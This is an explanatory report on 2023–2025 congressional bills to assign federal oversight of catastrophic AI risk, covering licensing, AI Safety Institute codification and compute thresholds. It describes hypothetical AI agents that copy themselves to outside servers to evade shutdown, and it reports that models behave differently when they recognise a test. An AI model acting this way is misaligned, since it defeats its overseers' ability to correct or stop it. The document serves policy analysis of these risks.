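# Bills in Congress to put a federal body in charge of catastrophic AI risk, 2023–2025

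## The risk, the kinds of regulator and the path of a bill

Between 2023 and 2025, members of Congress proposed four ways of making a federal body responsible for the most serious risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), none of which became law. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a licensing regulator. In 2024, several members tried to make the AI Safety Institute, a new testing and standards body inside the Commerce Department, permanent by law. A group led by Senator Mitt Romney proposed a separate Commerce office that would review models before their release. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a testing program at the Department of Energy.

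All the bills deal with frontier models and catastrophic risk. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm to a whole society.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI model as a tool. For example, a man with no laboratory training who wants to spread a disease might ask a chatbot which pathogen to choose and how to grow it, and get good answers. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

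Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Suppose a company assigns a long programming job to an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer by itself. A scheduled shutdown would interrupt the job, so the agent copies itself to servers elsewhere without being told to. It keeps running after the engineers switch off the original, and nobody knows where all the copies are.

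The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Its definition is stricter, requiring "no clear path to regaining control", and it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. But it relied on evidence published before December 2025. In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a House Democrat called for containment language in a pending AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The next month, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). These incidents make it hard to treat the subject as purely theoretical, though they were not catastrophes.

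A law written with only the would-be poisoner in mind will probably focus on users and on the moment of release. It might require tests of what a model can explain about pathogens, checks on who buys access, and duties that start when outsiders can use the model. None of this helps with the runaway agent, which has no customer to screen, may know nothing useful about pathogens, and escaped from inside the company before release. Likewise, rules on containment and emergency shutdown do little about a chatbot that never leaves its server and does everything a would-be poisoner asks.

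Some measures reduce the risks of both misuse and loss of control. Guarding a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, makes it harder for thieves to steal the model and for the model to copy itself. The two risks differ most in what testing has to establish. An examiner assessing misuse mainly needs to know what a model can do, while one assessing loss of control also needs to know how it tends to behave when nobody is checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Good behavior during a test is therefore weak evidence of good behavior afterwards.

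### Four powers

Whatever the risk, Congress has to decide how much a federal body can require of a company. The table lists the powers Congress could give that body, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What officials can do | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Publish guidance and test methods, and test models whose developers agree | Make the refusal public, and little else |
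| Compulsory testing | Demand access to a model and evaluate it | Seek the fines or court orders that the statute provides |
| Blocking a release | Examine a model beforehand and forbid its release | Penalize a release that defies the ban, or ask a court to stop it |
| Licensing | Set conditions for permission to build or release a model | Deny or revoke the permission, which makes further work illegal |

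A company complies with a compulsory testing law by handing over its model, however alarming the results, and may then release the model unless another clause forbids it. The law gives the government the test results and the assurance that testing will happen. Hawley defended the Energy Department plan on roughly this ground in September 2026, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

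Blocking and licensing differ mainly in who has to make the case. Officials with a power to block must find grounds for stopping a particular model, whereas a company that needs a license must first show that it meets the conditions, and has no permission until the regulator answers. A drafter can narrow the difference by requiring clearance before every release. Licensing can also start earlier. In the scheme proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems. Starting early matters a good deal for the runaway agent, because a power that begins at release comes too late if the agent escapes during development.

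Some proposals don't fit neatly on the scale. A House bill that Roll Call describes would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. That is a strong power, but officials would use it after something had gone wrong. Strong legal powers also don't guarantee an effective regulator. A voluntary institute with good tests and willing companies might learn more than a licensing office without good engineers, which would be approving models it could not judge.

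### Compute thresholds

A compulsory power also needs a rule for deciding which companies it covers, since nobody proposes to license the smallest AI projects. The rule is usually a compute threshold, which brings a model under the law if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares this with thresholds in business regulation, such as the exemption from some federal record-keeping duties for firms with less than $500,000 in annual revenue.

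American proposals repeatedly use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models above that threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10²⁵. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁶ would therefore take about 20,000 of these chips running for six months. They estimate the cost at about $70 million, using optimistic assumptions about chip rental and excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

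Drafters like compute as a measure for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it at little expense, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model's design. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a worse model. Because compute costs money, the burden falls on rich companies and spares university labs. Compute is also useful for addressing loss of control because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model that already exists.

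Still, compute is only a rough proxy for risk. More compute usually means fewer errors on the training task, fewer errors usually mean greater capability, and greater capability usually means greater risk, but each link is imprecise. Heim and Koessler would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

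The main weakness is that algorithms and training data improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. If a capability needed exactly 10²⁶ operations when Congress set that number as the threshold, a developer could reach it two years later with 10²⁴ at the tenfold rate, or with 2.5 × 10²⁵ if the requirement only halved each year. Either way, the law would no longer cover a new model with the same capability. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year, says regulation based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

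Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and chips keep getting cheaper for the work they do. So more companies cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. The same threshold can become too high to cover efficient dangerous models and too low to exclude ordinary ones, so Heim and Koessler see reasons to move it in either direction.

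Developers can also add capability after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute, but they recommend leaving them out of the count because remeasuring every new version would be impractical. That advice looks weaker now than in 2024, because much of the recent progress has come from letting models compute for longer while they answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. None of the three threshold regimes Ansari surveys imposes any duty based on this kind of computing.

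One answer is to let an agency revise the compute threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that this flexibility is necessary, and prefers a definition based on performance, under which a system counts as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on broad tests. That definition would go out of date more slowly, but officials could not apply it before training, when they know the planned compute but not how the system will perform.

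### How a bill moves, and where it stops

Each Congress lasts two years. The 118th ran from January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025, and the 119th runs from January 3, 2025 to January 3, 2027.

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to take it up, and most bills get no further. If the chair schedules it, the members hold a markup, a meeting where they amend the text and vote on it. A majority of the committee can then report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber. The bill is then eligible for a vote there, but the majority party's leaders decide which bills get time on the floor.

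The Senate can pass a bill within minutes by unanimous consent, if a senator asks that it pass and nobody objects. Senators often make their objections known in advance. A bill that draws an objection needs days of floor time and, for most legislation, 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, after which a simple majority can pass it. Neither party held 60 seats in this period (Democrats and their allies began the 118th Congress with 51, and Republicans began the 119th with 53), so an AI bill that any senator opposed needed many votes from the other party. The House can pass a bill by simple majority. Both chambers must then agree on the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto.

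Sponsors who cannot get floor time often try to attach their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. In July 2025, a senator introduced *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), which would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. The defense act signed that December created a very similar committee. An earlier defense act had put the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into statute, according to Lawfare. However, negotiators from the two chambers can drop a contested provision from the final text. The 2027 bill had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense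 Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

When a Congress ends, every unfinished bill lapses, including those that a committee has approved. A sponsor can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again at referral. The 2024 bills lapsed on January 3, 2025. The Energy Department bill, introduced in the 119th Congress, has until January 3, 2027, to pass.

### Who was responsible under existing law

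When the first of these proposals appeared in 2023, no statute gave any federal agency explicit responsibility for loss of control. Congress had still not enacted any broad regulatory authority over AI by June 2025, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by its own policy researchers at the Congressional Research Service. The gap remained in autumn 2026. The only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. In late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

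The closest thing to such a regulator in law is the Pentagon committee created by Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" (2025). The committee must develop a strategy for advanced AI that includes ensuring humans can override the AI. But the strategy covers only the Defense Department's own use of AI, and the committee's authority expires on December 31, 2027.

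The executive branch has restricted models anyway. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted them on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that President Trump has taken control of the release of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. Export law lets officials hold back a model for a time, but it does not require them to test whether the developer can control the model.

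## 2023: the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

The first of the four proposals grew out of hearings that Blumenthal and Hawley held in 2023. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. They heard witnesses on AI regulation in May and July, announced a framework for a law on September 8, and held another hearing on it four days later.

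### Witnesses ask for a regulator

At the May 16 hearing, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate his industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Senator Lindsey Graham argued for licensing by comparing AI to nuclear power plants, which can't be built without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an agency that could issue AI licenses and revoke them. Altman agreed, as did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the technology. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred that existing agencies enforce rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a license.

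Senator John Kennedy then asked Altman for specific reforms in plain English, and Altman gave three. A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the license. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as one for whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit the results. The self-replicating model in Altman's example closely resembles the runaway agent described earlier.

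Still, loss of control was a side issue at the May hearing. The senators asked mostly about elections, jobs, copyright and children, and near the end Marcus remarked that they had hardly talked about long-term risk. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models that existed then did not call for a licensing agency, but he wanted one for the much more powerful systems he expected later.

The subject became central at the July 25 hearing. Blumenthal opened it by describing the public's fear of an AI that is out of control and copies itself, according to a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, and he wanted it to both write rules and invest in research on countermeasures, for example against an AI "programmed to resist any turning off".

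Two of the three witnesses had worked on the risk of losing control of AI. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, listed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" among future risks. He asked for licenses that would require people and organizations to evaluate and reduce potential harm. By his calculations, the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not explain that figure at the hearing. He said some risk would remain, especially from people who ignore the rules.

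The other was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In written testimony (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*), he said he had spent the past decade researching the question of "how do we maintain power, forever, over entities" that will become more powerful than people. He supported licensing and a national agency, and he proposed four further rules. Two were a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. A third would require operators to trigger a kill switch if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. The fourth would make companies withdraw any system that broke the rules until they could show it would not happen again. Russell thought the threat of withdrawal would do more than government research could. He estimated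 that startups pursuing human-level AI were attracting roughly $10 billion a month in investment, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and he wanted companies to have a reason to spend some of it on understanding their systems.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more worried about biological weapons. He thought AI might help many more people make them within two or three years. He expected risks from truly autonomous models to come later, though perhaps not much later. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and government security specialists. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests.

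### What a license would require

The framework, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, has fewer than 600 words under five headings, the first of which covers licensing. Companies would have to register with "an independent oversight body" if they develop either "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The second category has little to do with catastrophic risk and could include a small company selling face-matching software.

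A licensed developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain four programs, which the senators do not define. Risk management usually means identifying what could go wrong and acting on it, and pre-deployment testing usually means examining a model before release. Data governance usually covers how a company selects, protects and uses the data that goes into a model, and adverse incident reporting usually means telling officials when something has gone wrong.

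Each condition requires a developer to have a program, but none sets a result the program must achieve. At the July hearing, Blumenthal contrasted two companies that could both say they had a pre-deployment testing program. Anthropic had worked for months with leading biosecurity experts to test its model, while an unnamed company had used graduate students.

The body would have authority to audit companies seeking licenses, so officials could check some of this directly. It would also work with other enforcers. The senators, both former state attorneys general, suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general the power to enforce the law alongside the federal body, which would let a state act when the body would not.

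The body's staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. These were meant to limit regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the "revolving door" of people moving between the two. The body would also track technical developments and the economic effects of AI, including on employment. It would run a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models, significant incidents and failures that had caused harm.

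The other four headings cover more familiar ground:

- **Legal accountability.** The oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court over harms such as privacy breaches and civil rights violations, and Congress would directly ban some uses, such as sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights.
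- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI.
- **Consumers and children.** People would get notice when AI makes important decisions about them, a right to human review and control over their personal data, with strict limits on generative AI involving children.

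### What the senators left open

Blumenthal called the document a blueprint and invited criticism, so it would be unfair to read it as a finished law. But the strength of a licensing system depends on the questions the document leaves open. Witnesses and senators had already proposed answers to several of them.

| Question | In the framework | Suggestions at the 2023 hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Which body? | An independent one, with no name, budget or place in government | Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organization; Blumenthal cared less about the name than about enforcement power and resources |
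| Which general-purpose models? | "Sophisticated" ones, with GPT-4 as the example | Altman called a compute threshold the easiest rule, but preferred one based on capabilities |
| What must a model pass? | No stated test | Altman proposed a test for self-replication; Amodei proposed a set of tests with outside and government testers |
| What if a company refuses or fails? | No stated penalty | Graham wanted the agency to revoke licenses; Russell wanted forced withdrawal from the market |

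The framework does not clearly require every company to get a license. The heading calls for a licensing regime, but the sentence that creates the duty only requires companies to register. *Oversight of AI* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, combines the two, so that companies would have to register and then pursue a license. That is the natural reading, and witnesses at the September hearing spoke as though it were settled.

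Supporters differed on when a company would need a license. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to pass the plan, describes a license that companies would need to develop an advanced model. At the September 12 hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the license to a driver's license and said a company could not make its model available "until you pass through that gate" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, vol. 3, 2025). Smith's version would not require a license for training or internal use, which is when the runaway agent escaped.

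### What could still reach loss of control

The framework does not mention loss of control, which Blumenthal had raised at the start of a hearing six weeks earlier. It also leaves out his idea that the agency should fund countermeasures. The term "safety brakes" changed meaning too. In July, Blumenthal used it for a requirement that developers be able to terminate an AI system, and spoke of a model "spreading like a virus". The framework's examples of safety brakes are notifying people of automated decisions and letting them request a human review. These are useful protections for people affected by such decisions, such as rejected loan applicants, but they would not stop an AI agent from copying itself between servers.

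A determined regulator could still have read the four license conditions broadly. Under risk management, it could have asked developers how they would contain a model during training and shut it down. Under pre-deployment testing, it could have required Altman's self-replication test. Incident reporting could have covered a model that tried to leave its developer's servers, even if the attempt failed. Companies had no duty to report such attempts at the time, as Blumenthal pointed out in July. Officials could also have argued that the safety brakes included an emergency shutdown, because the framework introduces its examples of them with the word "including".

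Under the framework, a regulator interested mainly in deepfakes and facial recognition could have run the licensing system without ever asking about loss of control. The Center for AI Policy recommended that the licensing body consider a model's overall "controllability" and ask how well a developer's safeguards worked and where they fell short. It also recommended that developers submit analyses of autonomous replication and strategic deception. These additions would have made the framework a serious attempt to prevent loss of control.

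William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified at the September hearing that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is "science fiction, not reality". He argued that an AI model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output. The output can do no harm unless someone connects it to something harmful, he said, so people should place a human between the model and any critical application. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true".

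Dally's precaution works only where companies take it, and they have strong commercial reasons not to, since an agent that waits for approval at every step saves its user less time. There were already signs of this in May 2023, when Marcus told the subcommittee that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model use the internet and write and run code. Amodei said in July that such systems did not yet work very well, but might be "a taste of the future". He was right, and the case for keeping a human in between now looks more like an argument for a rule than against one. Dally was less dismissive in his written testimony. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, he accepted that frontier models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect, and that companies should not release them before they are safe.

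### The argument over licensing

Hawley was among the first to doubt the need for an agency. When the May witnesses called for one, he answered that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of a very large claim would change companies' behavior well before any verdict.

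The framework combines a regulator with private lawsuits and possibly state enforcement. The lawsuits and state enforcement do not depend on federal officials staying independent, and in July Blumenthal had described private lawsuits as a good check on captured agencies. The conflict-of-interest rules address the staff's personal incentives, but they would not help if the agency had to rely on the companies for its technical knowledge. The framework does not mention funding, although Blumenthal had warned in May that if Congress created ten new agencies without giving them money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

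Some also worried that licensing would protect the large companies asking for it. Marcus told Senator Peter Welch that rules might become so burdensome that only big companies could comply, while doing little for safety. Altman agreed that this was a danger, and also feared that heavy regulation would let China or another country move ahead. He proposed placing the burden on OpenAI, Google and the few others at the frontier, with lighter rules for startups, researchers and open-source projects. That is a good approach if the law contains a threshold, but the framework doesn't include one. The Center for AI Policy suggested several thresholds, which the regulator would adjust as algorithms improved, and a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection.

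Open models are harder to fit into a licensing system. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do. Amodei explained in July that a developer loses these options once it releases a model in an uncontrolled way. He did not think the open models of 2023 were very dangerous and saw room for small and medium ones, but he believed the largest were heading down "a very dangerous path". Bengio, who had supported open source throughout his career, agreed that the government should define which systems are too dangerous to release without careful evaluation. A license that required developers to repair or recall a model after release would in practice stop them from publishing its weights. Whether that is a flaw or a benefit depends on how dangerous one thinks the model is. The senators took no position on this in the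 framework.

The main practical difficulty was that nobody knew how to test reliably for the worst risks. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, argued that the government needs to define safety, responsibility and harm before it can properly license companies. Amodei told the July hearing that the science of testing AI was at an early stage, and that regulation would be "a rubber stamp" unless officials could measure the risks. He wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, to improve the tests.

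Bengio saw the same uncertainty as a reason to set up an agency soon. Congress could not know which rules it would need in two or three years, he said, so it needed a body that could keep revising them. Amodei made a similar point by comparing AI to the early years of flight, when engineers were still learning why planes crash and the rules had to change with each discovery. This argument seems stronger for the agency than for the license. Officials can begin collecting reports and developing tests before they know what a safe model looks like. If they issue licenses at that stage, they are vouching for models on weak evidence, and companies may cite the license in their defense when something goes wrong.

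Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that the proposals did not go far enough. He told the September hearing that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but were "half measures" that companies tend to reduce to box-checking. He wanted firm duties on companies and bans on some practices, such as predictive policing. He also wanted lawmakers to ask whether particular systems should exist at all. Smith, who supported the framework, also said licensing would not be enough for every problem.

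Other proposals in 2023 would have divided the work differently. Welch told the May hearing that he and Senator Michael Bennet would reintroduce their Digital Commission Act, which would create an independent commission for digital technology. He wanted it to cover social media as well as AI, and compared it to the bodies Congress had created for railroads and Wall Street. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing agencies were competent to regulate AI, according to the law firm Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023). Dally also favored building on the rules for each sector, with extra licensing or certification for high-risk services. Senator Chris Coons had already objected in May that existing regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery conceded the point. Relying on sector regulators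 would also leave a gap, because although a drug regulator can judge an AI that helps design medicines, a general-purpose model that escapes from a laboratory belongs to no sector.

### No licensing bill followed

Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023). He and Hawley do not appear to have introduced one. The framework's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, gives no bill number and lists the document as proposed but not enacted (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). The entry is based on a copy from September 2024, a year after the announcement.

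The two senators' 2023 bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, dealt with lawsuits. They introduced it some weeks before the July hearing, before they released the framework. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post, and the bill would have made clear that AI companies could not use this protection. Hawley described it as guaranteeing Americans the right to sue companies that develop or deploy AI. The bill put into legislative form part of the framework's second heading, and Hawley's own preference from May, but it created no regulator and no duty to test anything. A right to sue can make a company more careful, but a claim comes only after someone has been harmed. The senators did not return to the idea of a federal gatekeeper for advanced models until 2025, when they proposed the testing program at the Energy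 Department.

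## 2024: bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law

Amodei had urged Congress in 2023 to fund better AI testing at NIST. In 2024, two bills would have given that work a lasting basis in law without adding any regulation.

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST in 2023. Its job was to lead federal efforts on AI safety, including the evaluation of advanced models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The administration acted on its own authority and no statute mentioned the institute, so a later president could rename it, change its work or close it without asking Congress. Codifying the institute, or writing it into statute, would mean that only Congress could abolish it.

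Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has argued for a statute mostly for the sake of continuity. At a hearing in early 2026, he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and said the government needed a body with a long-term mission. His argument is a good one, particularly for testing, because evaluators learn most when they can compare new models with old ones using the same methods, and specialists may not take a job that could vanish after the next election.

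### Two bills for one institute

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) in April 2024 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. In September, Obernolte and California Democrat Ted Lieu, who together led the House's task force on AI, introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497). Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee, joined them as sponsors.

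The table compares the Senate bill as its committee reported it with the House bill as introduced.

| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for creating it | 90 days | None, and only if Congress provides the money |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI safety and reliability, support voluntary standards, and inform governments and the public |
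| Money | No amount | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Special posts for technical experts | 30, until the end of 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Expiry | None for the institute; its testing program with the Energy Department ends after seven years | The whole center ends after six years |

Both bodies would have been part of NIST and worked with a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups. The Senate's institute would have assessed AI systems, supported red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), catalogued existing tests and checked whether they worked. It would also have published security tools for AI developers and methods for detecting AI-generated content. The House center could have tracked the capabilities and limitations of AI over time, researched how to measure safety, and advised other agencies on managing AI risks.

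The Senate bill lost much of its safety language in committee, keeping the word mainly in the institute's name. As introduced, it called for research into measuring the safety of models, practices for "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI, and guidelines to help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm. The reported version calls for "reliable and secure" development instead, and its list of functions no longer includes the safety research or the incident tracking. The House sponsors took "safety" out of the name but kept it in almost every clause. In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, preferred the House mission as broader and more focused on safety, but preferred the Senate's name because similar bodies abroad were also called safety institutes.

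NIST already had authority to appoint up to 15 critical technical experts outside the normal hiring process, in addition to its ordinary staff. Cantwell and Young wanted to double that limit to 30. The House bill kept it at 15 and extended the authority from 2027 to 2029, according to a summary of the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the authority would still expire before the center the House bill would create. It considered even 30 posts "extremely restrictive" for an industry growing so quickly.

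### Testing by consent

The Senate bill went further than the House bill on testing. It would have given the Commerce and Energy Departments a year to set up a joint program of testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests. Officials could have used the national laboratories' computers and expertise, including classified facilities where necessary. They would have developed automated tests, in versions that needed high, medium and low amounts of computing where practicable, and studied how to make testing cheaper.

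Participation in the program would have been voluntary, with no consequences for vendors that declined. The bill required the departments to offer vendors an opportunity to test their foundation models, which are general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Vendors of robots and AI agents built on such models would have had the same opportunity. Under a separate clause, the program did not require anyone to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information.

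Two details of the bill could have weakened the program. The national laboratories would normally have charged NIST for their computers and staff, yet the bill authorized no money for the testing. Officials were also to judge the program after three years by how well it encouraged collaboration and the use of AI, and it could have done well on both measures without finding any dangerous capabilities.

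The Senate bill offered companies confidentiality to persuade them to take part. Each company would decide which of its material was confidential. That material would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and only the company and the institute could see it. NIST could share aggregated information with other agencies and the public after removing identifying details.

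Read literally, this clause would have barred the institute from showing the Defense Department a company's confidential test data, even if the data suggested that a model could help someone build a weapon. The Future of Life Institute thought some secrecy was appropriate because companies were sharing data voluntarily, but it wanted an exception for national security, which seems sensible. The House bill, as introduced, had no comparable confidentiality clause and protected companies in a different way.

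### No new regulator

Each bill contained a clause denying NIST any new enforcement authority. Both therefore relied on voluntary standards, the weakest of the four powers, and NIST could not have fined a company or delayed a release.

The House bill added three limits. It gave no regulatory authority to any federal, state, tribal or local agency, and it did not require any company to share data. If a company did give NIST information under the bill, none of those agencies could use that information to regulate the company.

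Suppose a developer gives the center a new model and logs from its own tests, which show that the model once tried to copy itself to an outside server. The center could discuss the problem with the developer and design a better test for it. A state regulator could not rely on the logs to order stronger containment. The regulator could still act on the same facts if it obtained them another way, since the bill left existing reporting duties in place. But no federal agency had clear responsibility for this kind of risk, so the regulator might have had no other way to obtain them.

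The Future of Life Institute called this restriction "highly risky" because it would apply even when the information revealed an urgent danger. The argument for the restriction is that companies will share less if they expect disclosures to lead to enforcement, and a voluntary program can offer them little else in return. But the clause was broader than necessary, because Congress could have protected companies from penalties for what they disclosed while still letting officials use the information to prevent serious harm.

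### Which risks the bills covered

The Senate bill's priorities for the testing program included "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", meaning an AI system's ability to attack computers by itself, and weaknesses in AI software. The other priorities were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. Officials also had to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone create a pandemic.

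Most of the list concerns misuse, though the cyber item also bears on loss of control, because an agent that can break into computers unaided could use the same skill to get out of its developer's network. The list ended with "such other capabilities" as either department considered necessary, so officials could have added self-replication or the ability to evade shutdown, but they didn't have to. A list of capabilities also does not clearly cover how a model tends to behave when nobody is checking.

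The Senate bill mentioned control directly in a less prominent provision, which allowed the White House science office to set up prize competitions for AI research. The possible subjects included "safety and controls for artificial intelligence applications" and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behavior. Both are relevant to a runaway agent, but the list also included ship propulsion, new materials and fentanyl detection.

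The House bill had no comparable list and did not mention cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, autonomy or loss of control. It called for research to reduce the risk of misuse and to help AI systems withstand attacks and unexpected inputs. It would also have required the center to assess scenarios in which AI systems "could be deployed to create risks" for economic or national security. That wording better fits a person who uses AI to cause harm than a model that escapes before anyone deploys it.

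The House bill came closest to addressing loss of control in its definition of red-teaming, which included the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". That phrase is broad enough to cover both a model that disobeys a shutdown command and a chatbot that is rude to customers. A director could have used it to justify testing for loss of control, but the bill would not have required such tests.

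### Supporters and committee votes

Both AI companies and groups that wanted stronger regulation supported writing the institute into law. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cohere and Scale AI among the endorsers, along with Carnegie Mellon University and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. It also lists Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, which had backed the licensing framework a year earlier. More than 45 companies, technology organizations and AI safety advocates urged passage of the Senate bill on the Monday before the committee vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

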